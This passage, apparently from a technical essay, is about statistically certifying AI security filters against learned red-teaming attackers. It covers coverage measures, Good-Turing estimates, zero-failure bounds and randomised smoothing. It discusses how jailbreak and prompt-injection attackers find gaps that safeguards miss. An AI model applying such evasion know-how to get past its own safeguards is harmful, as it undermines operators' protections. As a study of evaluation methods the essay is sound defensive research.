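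A catalogue is best at exposing gaps. If one had included an entry for attacks spread over several sessions, that entry would have been empty, revealing the gap that Chu found.

A ticked box for a category of attack is much less informative. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* scores coverage by counting how many of six threat categories the attacker activated, so an attacker with 995 successes in one category and one in each of the other five would score six out of six. One category can also include very different attacks. OWASP warns that an agent may resist a hostile instruction in a single message but obey it when the attacker builds up to it over ten. A catalogue also contains only techniques that somebody has already described, whereas laboratories turned to learned attackers partly to find new ones.

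### Diversity of the attacks

Since one box can fill up with copies of the same idea, some researchers measure how much the attacks differ from one another. They use an embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, took the average distance *d*_b between pairs of attacks written for the same harmful request *b*, and compared a trained attacker with the same model before training:

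diversity retained = Σ_b *d*_b(trained) / Σ_b *d*_b(untrained).

In three runs, the attackers wrote jailbreaks against a defender that kept learning from their successes. By the end, the diversity of their attacks had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its starting value, while their first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. They still produced valid attacks for all 26 requests in the evaluation, so counting the requests covered would not have revealed the loss of diversity. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so an early measurement would have suggested that training increased it. Three runs with one pair of models are limited evidence, but the pattern fits the collapse in diversity that reward-driven training tends to produce.

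The ratio compares the variety of the trained attacker's attacks with that of the untrained attacker's. If the untrained model only ever writes role-play stories, a ratio of 1 means that the trained attacker's stories are as varied as before. The distance between two texts is also a poor guide to whether they exploit different weaknesses. Two emails on unrelated subjects can exploit the same gap in a filter, while changing a single word in one of them may make it exploit a different gap.

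*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts near-duplicates by comparing the building blocks of each attack. It calculates an effective number of attacks,

*N*_eff = (Σ_v *w*_v)² / Σ_u Σ_v *w*_u *w*_v ρ_uv,

where *w*_v is the weight of attack *v* and ρ_uv is the similarity of two attacks, from 0 to 1. Ten attacks with equal weights and a similarity of 0.8 between every pair count as 100/82, or about 1.2 attacks. Failed attacks get no weight, which prevents a large pile of failures from passing for variety. But if the tool blocks everything, all the weights are zero and the formula is undefined. That is the case where a certifier most needs a coverage figure.

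### Activity inside the neural network

Testers of ordinary software often count the lines of code their tests run, because a fault in a line cannot show up until a test runs it. This count is less useful for neural networks, where almost every input runs all the code. Researchers have therefore tried to build a similar measure from activations, the numbers a network's neurons produce as they process an input. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, lists several such measures and notes that testers can use them to decide when to stop testing.

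Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input has pushed above a chosen threshold. A finer version divides each neuron's usual range into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests have reached. Boundary coverage counts activations outside that range. Layer measures record which neurons are most active in each layer. Surprise adequacy measures how far an input's activations lie from those the training data produced.

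These measures need access to the inside of the model, and they are only weakly connected to attacks. In a network of 100 neurons, two harmless files could give complete neuron coverage if each activated a different half. But the neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, and an attack may depend on a particular one. Surprise adequacy uses the whole activation pattern, but a good attack on a detector is designed to resemble ordinary input, so a search for surprising inputs may lead away from it. ETSI itself cites a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. ETSI's report also deals only with the machine-learning component, so the measures don't cover any rules, signatures and permissions around the model.

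### Estimates from repeated discoveries

A different approach uses the attacker's record of discoveries. If almost every success repeats an earlier one, the attacker has probably found most of what it can, but if many successes have occurred only once, it is likely to find more. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimator while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts.

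Suppose an attacker has succeeded 2,000 times, and the laboratory sorts these successes into 60 kinds. Twelve kinds occurred once (singletons) and six occurred twice (doubletons). Now set aside one of the 2,000 successes at random. The chance that it was the only one of its kind is 12/2,000, and to somebody who had seen just the other 1,999, it would have been new. The Good-Turing estimate therefore puts the chance that the next success is of a new kind at

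*f*₁/*n* = 12/2,000 = 0.6 per cent,

where *f*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* the number of successes.

Chao's estimator addresses a separate question, how many kinds there are in all. With *f*₂ for the number of doubletons, it gives

60 + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 60 + 144/12 = 72.

The test has therefore probably missed at least 12 kinds of attack. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) also gives a formula for how quickly further testing should find them. With these counts, another 2,000 successes would reveal about 7.6 of the 12.

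Chao's formula gives only a minimum for the number of missing kinds, because any number of very rare kinds can exist without appearing in the counts. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through a case where a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers fall into six kinds, with three singletons and two doubletons, and the example assumes that 21 more kinds exist, each with a probability of 1 per cent. Good-Turing estimates the chance of a new kind at 20 per cent, close to the true 21 per cent, but Chao's formula estimates only 2.25 missing kinds when there are 21.

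Both estimates also rest on a handful of observations. If three of the six doubletons in the first example each occurred once more, only three doubletons would remain and Chao's estimate would jump from 72 to 84. For Good-Turing, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*).

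For 2,000 successes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 11.4 percentage points. The usual error is probably much smaller, but a certifier could guarantee only that the chance of a new kind of attack is below 12 per cent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 successes.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same ratio to software developers as a cautious upper bound. The ratio is cautious on average, but a laboratory has only one sample, and the ratio from that sample can be too low. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the ratio was at or above the true value in 53 per cent of samples.

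### What fuzzing has learned about these estimates

In security, these estimators have mostly been used in fuzzing, which means testing a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer was used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not set a minimum amount of fuzzing or an acceptable remaining risk, and individual researchers decided from experience when to stop. He proposed that certifiers set a threshold for the estimated risk and state the conditions on the certificate.

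A laboratory whose attacker never gets through has no successes to sort, just like a fuzzing campaign that finds no faults. Böhme instead sorts every input by what the program does with it, such as which branches of the code it runs, and treats a fault as a new kind of behaviour. The chance that the next input reveals a fault then cannot exceed the chance that it reveals any new behaviour. In an example from *STADS* (2018), an earlier paper of Böhme's, the chance of new behaviour was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day. A prompt-injection filter has no obvious counterpart to code branches, so a laboratory would have to choose its own categories of behaviour and justify them.

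The estimates also apply only to the test attacker. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the test attacker's next success is of kind *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share of real attacks of that kind. Good-Turing estimates the sum of *p*ᵢ over the kinds not yet seen, but the buyer wants the sum of *q*ᵢ over those kinds. A kind that the test attacker cannot produce has *p*ᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to the first sum. Even if it made up half of all real attacks, the laboratory would still report 0.6 per cent and 72 kinds. Böhme therefore limits the claim to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas can use the same ratio to estimate a figure for real users, but only because their reports come from those users.

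The formulas also assume that every sample comes from the same distribution, but many modern fuzzers learn, using feedback from earlier inputs to choose later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given fault grows during the campaign. Reaching the estimated risk level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

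Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that Good-Turing can err in the other direction too, overestimating when categories occur together. In their illustration, the 100th input enters a new part of a program and runs about a thousand new pieces of code at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their method counts the inputs that contain singletons (categories seen only once) instead of the singletons, which gives 0.03. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. An attack with several new features could cause the same kind of jump, and the same remedy should work.

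Some fuzzing researchers suggest waiting until singletons no longer outnumber doubletons, on the theory that feedback has by then had most of its effect. Under this rule, the attacker in the example would have to continue, because it has 12 singletons and 6 doubletons. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan to test the rule on programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

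### Applying the estimates to learned attackers

Learned attackers change more than fuzzers do. Earlier discovery counts can't predict a late breakthrough like the one against Data Sentinel. Collapse is more misleading. Suppose the attacker with 2,000 successes settles on one familiar kind of attack and adds 8,000 more successes of that kind. The Good-Turing estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.12 per cent, although the attacker has explored nothing new. The lower figure may describe the collapsed attacker quite well, but it gives the buyer no reason to be more confident in the tool.

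Laboratories can avoid part of this problem by freezing the attacker after training and drawing new, independent attacks from the frozen version. This restores the assumption behind the formulas, but the estimate then applies only to that version.

The estimate depends at least as much on the categories as on the sampling. If the laboratory treats every distinct text as its own kind, all 2,000 successes may be singletons, and the estimated chance of a new kind is 100 per cent. If it uses three broad kinds, each with hundreds of successes, the estimate is zero. The laboratory should therefore fix its categories before the test. A sensible rule is to count two attacks as the same kind if one fix would stop both. Automatic labels are convenient but less meaningful. Tava, for example, assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, or to "Other", by the similarity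 of their embeddings.

No published study seems to have checked Good-Turing or Chao estimates against a learned attacker whose full range of attacks was known. The closest work addresses related problems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good-Turing to estimate how often a deployed machine-learning system will meet conditions for which it has too little data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a 2026 preprint by Hirashima that uses capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how complete AI-run security audits are.

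Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two or more searches to estimate how many weaknesses they have all missed. If one attacker finds 40 kinds of weakness, a second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 are missing. The calculation assumes that the attackers search independently, which they may not do if they come from the same base model. If this raises the overlap to 27 kinds, the estimated total falls to about 44. The attackers have found 43 between them, so the test looks almost complete even if it has missed many more.

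Theodoro applied the method to actions missing from an AI agent's logs, where the true number was known. In simulations that met the method's assumptions, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number about 95 per cent of the time. When records of actions that one source could not capture were a fifth more likely to disappear from the other sources, it did so only 18.7 per cent of the time. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the failure could not be detected from the output. In a later experiment with real losses, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the sources included a record of the system's final state, but in only 10 when the sources were the two activity logs alone. The same mathematics applies to attacks, so these results suggest that a second learned attacker adds less to the estimate than a source of a different type, such as human testers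 or incident reports.

### A theorem about testing and repair

So far the tool has stood still while the attacker searched. In practice, vendors repair what testers find, and under some conditions this can close every gap. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a theorem about a finite set of *N* attacks and a process that runs in rounds. In each round, testers discover some open attacks and the defender repairs them. The theorem has three conditions:

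- Every repair works by the next round.
- Later updates never undo earlier protection.
- As long as an attack remains open, the chance of discovering it in the next round is at least ε, whatever has happened before.

The proof is short. An open attack survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The probability that any of the *N* attacks is still open is no larger than the sum of these, so

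P(some attack still open after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ *N*e^(−ε*t*).

Running ln(*N*/δ)/ε rounds is enough to bring this down to δ. With 10,000 attacks, ε = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 12,207 rounds, which would take 33 years at one round of testing and repair a day.

The size of the attack space has little effect on the number of rounds needed. A million attacks would need 16,812 rounds. The discovery chance has a much larger effect, and lowering ε to 0.0001 raises the requirement for the original 10,000 attacks to 122,061 rounds. Broad repairs also greatly reduce the number of rounds. If testers draw one of the 10,000 attacks at random each round and repair them one by one, repairing all of them takes 97,876 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the average is about 519.

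Nobody can observe ε, because it is a lower limit on the discovery chance of every open attack, including those nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing estimate does not supply it either, because it gives only the combined chance of all unseen kinds. A combined 0.6 per cent could be spread evenly over 12 kinds or belong almost entirely to one. The chance is zero in every round for an attack that the test attacker cannot produce, such as one hidden in an image when the attacker writes only text. That gap closes only if a repair for something else happens to cover it.

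Using several methods of discovery can raise ε above zero. If human testers take over in one round out of 100 and have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular attack in that round, the attack's average chance of being found per round is 0.001. Majumdar and Chavan also show that the chance may decline over time, as long as its sum over all future rounds is infinite. A collapsing attacker may violate even this condition. If the chance halves every round, the sum is finite and the attack may never be found.

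The other two conditions are also hard to meet, because further training can weaken protection that a model gained from earlier training. If the attack space grows with every new feature, the conclusion changes. Any given attack will still be repaired eventually, but there may never be a time when all attacks have been repaired.

These conditions are useful for checking claims of completeness. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system for finding and repairing weaknesses in language models. It reports that the system's discovery rate fell from 63.5 to 4.3 per cent after one repair, which it presents as validation that the repair was comprehensive. The drop is good evidence that the repair worked against the kinds of attack the system looks for. To conclude more, one would need some reason to think the search had a reasonable chance of finding the rest.

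### Why no fixed guardrail covers everything

The theorem may seem to contradict a result by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails, the filters and rules that block forbidden prompts. He argues that any fixed checker will be unable to verify some truth about forbidden prompts, so some hostile prompts will get through. He extends the argument to real systems, which limit prompt length, and adds that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

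Vassilev shows that every fixed defence misses some attack, while Majumdar and Chavan show that a changing defence can eventually stop each attack. Both results can hold at once. For example, a defence that by round *t* has learned to block the first *t* attacks on an infinite list always misses some attacks, but it blocks attack number 500 from round 500 onwards. On a finite list, the defence can eventually block every attack.

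Vassilev's conclusion for limited prompts also seems stronger than his proof supports. The proof shows that the checker cannot verify a certain truth about the length of the shortest program that could output a given prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without settling this. A filter that blocked everything would miss no attacks, so any real limit must come from the need to let legitimate prompts through, which the proof does not consider. However, his practical advice does not depend on the theorem. He recommends searching for new hostile prompts and updating the guardrails, which is the same process that Majumdar and Chavan analyse.

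### Attacks in the laboratory and in the field

A test may also cover many attacks that hardly anybody uses. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives one of the few counts. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, and only 12 (3 per cent) appeared in records from customers' computers. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with an AI brand in its name.

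The count probably understates AI-related attacks. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they could not include a sample that first circulated later. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies by digital fingerprint. Changing one byte of a file changes its fingerprint, so an attacker that generates a new file for each victim would largely escape this search. On the other hand, the collection criteria were broad, and several of the 12 had only a loose connection to AI. The figure also covers malware in general, so it does not measure how often criminals use learned attackers against AI-based tools.

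The question of whether rare attacks make a test irrelevant resembles an older dispute among antivirus testers over malware created for tests. A laboratory has limited time, and a vendor can reasonably object to losing a certificate over attacks that no customer has faced. A product tuned to stop rare attacks may also raise more false alarms on ordinary work.

But frequency among samples is a poor guide to harm. One of the 12 files, a fake recipe application, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked it there, but a customer with a weaker product would have gained little from knowing that 97 per cent of the samples never left the laboratory. OWASP advises against dismissing severe outcomes merely because testers seldom observe them.

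Attackers also respond to defences, unlike the software users of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, who run into defects by accident. If a filter stops the common attacks, the rare ones become the attacker's best option. Majumdar and Chavan include this response in a model where an attacker decides how much effort to spend looking for a weakness. The attacker stays away if

*m*μ ≥ *vr*/*c*,

where *m* is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses first, μ the rate of repair after a break-in, *v* the value of access per unit of time, *r* the attacker's discoveries per unit of effort and *c* the cost of that effort. If AI makes the search ten times cheaper, the defender's side has to become ten times larger to have the same effect. An attack can therefore be rare today because it is not yet worth the trouble, and become common within the life of a certificate.

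Rarity is a good reason to test an attack later or less often, but a weak one for leaving it out of a security claim. OWASP's procedure offers a sensible compromise in which testers remove attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, but keep them on file in case circumstances change.

A laboratory can also use field data to check how much the attacker missed. After the test, it can collect attacks that victims have reported, sort them into the same kinds as before and count how many of those kinds the attacker had found. If the attacker had found 30 out of 40, the test covered 75 per cent of the kinds reported from the field. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, this figure does not depend on the attacker's own sampling. However, it leaves out attacks that victims do not notice or report, which are the detector's worst misses.

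## What failure rate a test can certify

An attacker's failed attempts are evidence of how often that attacker can beat the tool, even if it has missed whole families of attack. To use this evidence, a certifier has to turn a count such as "0 successes in 1,000 attempts" into a rate. The calculation is short, but it depends on conditions that learned attackers tend to break.

### From zero successes to a rate

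Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so the laboratory can rule out every value of *p* for which a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

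The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the adverse event. For 1,000 failed attacks, the bound is 0.299 per cent, or about 3 in 1,000.

If the tool's true failure rate equals this bound, a real attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1 − (1 − 0.00299)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 95 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound, which is the rate at which 1,000 attempts all fail only 5 per cent of the time. A clean test therefore cannot rule out a tool that an equally persistent attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of getting past. The tool may be far better than that, but 1,000 failed attempts are too few to establish it.

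Showing that the attacker's total chance of success is below 5 per cent takes a much longer test. If the attacker has *k* attempts, the laboratory needs *k* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 failed attempts, about 58 times *k*. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 58,400. The claim for the email filter described at the start, which allowed an outsider 10,000 attempts and one success in a thousand, therefore looks rather weak. A laboratory could support that rate with 2,995 failed attempts, but an attacker who made all 10,000 attempts at that rate would succeed ten times on average.

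Medicine has the same difficulty with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see zero events to ask how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but not for a failure to look properly, and a security test with a weak attacker has much the same flaw.

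### How a learned attacker breaks the conditions

The rule assumes independent attempts, a fixed tool, a fixed attacker and a grader who recognises every success.

If the attacker learns during the test, the rule at best bounds its average success rate over the run, which may be well below its rate at the end. Suppose the first 900 attempts had no chance of success and each of the last 100 had a 2 per cent chance. There would be a 13 per cent chance that all 1,000 failed, and the attacker's final success rate would then be nearly seven times the reported bound. Freezing the attacker and drawing new attempts fixes this, as it did for the Good-Turing estimate, but the attempts made during training no longer count towards *n*.

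The tool may also change during the evaluation. If the vendor repairs a flaw partway through, the earlier results are evidence about a version that the vendor will not sell, so strictly the count starts again at zero. A laboratory might carry over some of the earlier evidence after a small repair, but it would need a reason to believe that the repair did not weaken anything else.

Grading errors are easy to correct for if they are random. If the grader recognises only 80 per cent of successes, the bound for 1,000 attempts rises from 0.30 to 0.37 per cent. No such correction works if the grader misses the kinds of success the attacker tends to produce.

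Some attempts produce no result, for example because the attacker model refuses to write an attack or the simulator crashes. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, points out that an episode with an undefined outcome uses up part of the budget without supplying an observation. If 300 of the 1,000 attempts ended this way, *n* is 700 and the bound is 0.43 per cent. This bound applies only to attempts that reach a result, and Singh warns that it may not extend to all attempts if the attack itself affects which ones reach a result.

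### Ten thousand variants of one attack

Learned attackers violate independence more badly than any other condition. A search that rewrites its own best texts can easily produce 10,000 variants of one idea, such as a fake security notice. If the filter recognises fake security notices, it will probably block all 10,000. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on the failure rate, even though the laboratory has learned only how the filter handles one idea.

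Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for samples that come in clusters. If each cluster has *m* members and the correlation between outcomes within a cluster is ρ, then *n* attempts are worth about

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this to 10,000 failed attempts made up of 50 ideas with 200 variants each.

| Correlation within an idea (ρ) | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
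|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound about 20 times higher. The laboratory cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because the outcomes don't vary when every attack fails. It could borrow a value from a test of a similar tool where some attacks succeeded, but it is safer to treat each idea as one trial, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on ρ. If the attacker drew its 50 ideas independently, the laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that a new idea from the same attacker, also tried in 200 variants, has at most a 5.8 per cent chance of producing a success.

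What counts as one idea is partly a matter of judgement, but the rule suggested earlier for kinds of attack, that two belong together if one fix would stop both, is a reasonable start. For a search attack, it is cleaner to treat the whole search as one trial. The laboratory starts the attacker from the same initial state each time, with new random choices and no shared pool of texts, and records whether the run succeeds within its budget. The attacker can then learn within a run without affecting the calculation. Suppose 100 runs of 800 queries all fail. It seems fair to count these 80,000 queries as only 100 trials, which show with 95 per cent confidence that another such run has at most a 3 per cent chance of success.

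### The cost of telling close rates apart

Real tools usually let some attacks through, so a certifier may need to show that a rate is acceptable, not that it is zero. Singh gives a lower limit on the number of trials this takes. Suppose the procedure should certify a system with event rate *p*₀ at least 95 per cent of the time, and a slightly worse system with rate *p*₁ at most 0.625 per cent of the time. The average number of independent trials on the better system is then at least

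*d*(0.95, 0.00625) / *d*(*p*₀, *p*₁), where *d*(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

The function *d* measures how easily two rates can be told apart from data. In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the planner ordered two robots to move too close together in 45 per cent of ordinary episodes. Any test needs at least about 22,942 trials on average to tell 45 per cent from 46 per cent, and Singh's assessment had 40.

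Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With a margin of ten percentage points instead of one, the same formula gives about 230 trials. Security claims usually concern much lower failure rates, but small margins require many trials there too. Separating a filter that misses 1 attack in 1,000 from one that misses 2 in 1,000 takes at least 15,000 independent trials on average at the same error levels. If each trial is a full search of 800 queries, that comes to at least 12 million queries.

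Breaking a claim down by category requires still more attempts, as Singh notes. A thousand failed attempts, divided equally among ten categories of attack, leave 100 for each. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, a simple correction allows each only a 0.5 per cent chance of error, which raises the upper bound on each category's failure rate to 5.2 per cent. The overall figure of 0.3 per cent applies only to the mixture of categories the laboratory used.

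### Tests that can stop early

Laboratories like to look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, this can invalidate the error rate. For example, 299 failed attempts in a row are enough to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent. But a laboratory that restarts its count after each success will eventually see such a run from a tool whose rate is exactly 1 per cent, after about 1,900 attempts on average, and will then certify a tool that the test was designed to reject.

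A sequential test avoids this by keeping one running score from the first attempt. Singh's version compares a reference rate *p*₀ with a higher rate *q* that the certificate should exclude. The score starts at 1, and the laboratory certifies when it reaches 20. The laboratory multiplies the score by (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *q*) after each failed attack and by *p*₀/*q* after each success. With *p*₀ = 0.1 per cent and *q* = 1 per cent, a failed attack raises the score by about 0.9 per cent and a success cuts it to a tenth.

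The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the tool's true failure rate is 1 per cent or more on every attempt, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. This limit holds over the whole game, so the laboratory can check the score after every attempt and stop whenever it wishes. With no successful attacks, the tool passes after 332 attempts, compared with 299 in the fixed test. If one attack succeeds, the tool needs 587 attempts in total to pass, whereas the fixed test would have failed it.

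This test is attractive for learned attackers because the attempts do not have to be independent. But the error guarantee covers only tools whose chance of being breached is at least *q* on every attempt, given everything that has happened before. It does not cover a tool whose attacker improves late, as the one trained against Data Sentinel did, and the test may certify such a tool before the attacker improves.

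The reference rate, *p*₀, can also mislead readers of the result. Given enough time, this test will pass any tool with a steady failure rate below about 0.39 per cent, nearly four times *p*₀. This is expected, because the test is designed only to exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent, and the report should therefore quote that figure. Singh also treats a test that runs out of budget before reaching either result as unresolved. No test of this kind limits what an attacker does after certification.

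### Forecasting from a small test

Because direct testing takes so many trials, several research groups have tried to estimate rare failures from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses on one try may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They measure this probability for each prompt, which gives much more information than a single refusal, and study how the highest probability in a sample grows with the number of prompts.

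In the model, after a suitable transformation, the tail of these probabilities is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method fits this line to the ten highest values and extends it. If the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 10⁶ tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The model predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

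The team tested this with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on tests of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a certifier.

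Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Their forecasts can therefore estimate what an unchanged attacker would achieve with 100 times the budget, but not what a different attacker would achieve. The forecasts can still help with planning. The team used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attempts by a cheap attacker model or fewer attempts by a better one. The forecasts picked the right model 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the model that was more often right. When the true difference exceeded a factor of 100, they were right 79 per cent of the time.

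*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to measure small probabilities of harmful output with fewer samples. The method creates an unsafe version of the target model, samples from it, and weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful and each is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe model, the estimate for the original is (50/500)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimates of about that size from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct testing needs.

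The method can fail without much warning. If the unsafe model rarely produces one type of failure that the original does produce, most samples will miss it, and the few that include it will have enormous weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and notes that the estimate may collapse even when the sampler finds many failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, describes a similar problem for methods that search over inputs. For the rarest targets, these methods often find nothing and return an estimate of zero, which a certifier could easily mistake for evidence that the tool is safe.

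*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without the second one. It uses the model's internal activity to identify partly written outputs that seem to be heading for a failure, and repeatedly shifts the sampling budget towards them. These estimators suit the agent behind a prompt-injection filter, because the agent's response to a given text varies from run to run. They help less with a filter or malware classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input, because almost all the uncertainty is then about which inputs the attacker will find.

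### Adding what was known before the test

The same arithmetic applies when safety engineers certify software that should almost never fail. One of their methods is to combine test results with earlier evidence, such as the quality of the design and development process. Bayesian statistics does this with a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that describes what the assessor believed before the test. Few assessors can defend a complete distribution, and one chosen for convenience can hide optimistic assumptions.

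Conservative Bayesian methods ask the assessor for only a few beliefs and then use the least favourable prior that agrees with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. A simple case shows the principle. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the attacker cannot succeed at all, and suppose that otherwise it succeeds at some unknown rate *x*. After *n* failed attempts, the probability that the next *k* also fail is

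[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *x*)ⁿ].

The assessor takes the value of *x* that makes this chance smallest. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would have shown up in the test and a very low one would do little harm later. With θ = 50 per cent and 1,000 failed attempts, the chance that another 1,000 all fail is at least 83 per cent. With θ = 10 per cent, it is only 48 per cent. If θ is 50 per cent and 10,000 attempts have failed, the chance that the next 1,000 all fail is at least 97 per cent.

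If θ is zero, the worst case is zero as well, however long the test. Much of the argument therefore depends on the prior, which is hard to defend for learned filters. Most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked had looked strong in their original tests. An assessor would need some structural reason for confidence, such as the agent fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted text. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent, the more realistic assumption for a learned attacker.

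### Guarantees that need no attacker

The results of all these methods apply only to the attacker used in the laboratory, or to one that behaves like it. A mathematical proof, unlike any test, can set an upper bound on the success of every attacker, but it covers only attackers who stay within a precisely defined set of changes to an input.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain such a proof. The tool makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each one and decides by vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces the method to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who added random noise to images. If the vote has a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small change to the pixels can reverse it. Text and program files need another kind of randomness, because adding 0.3 to a word has no meaning.

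*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that takes a majority vote over copies of a file, each with bytes deleted at random. Suppose each byte has a 99.5 per cent chance of deletion and an attacker overwrites 128 bytes. All 128 are deleted with probability 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53 per cent, and the attack has no effect on those copies. The attacker can therefore change at most 47 per cent of the vote. If more than 97.4 per cent of the original file's copies were classified as malicious, a majority of the altered file's copies must be too. The proof holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and unlimited computing power.

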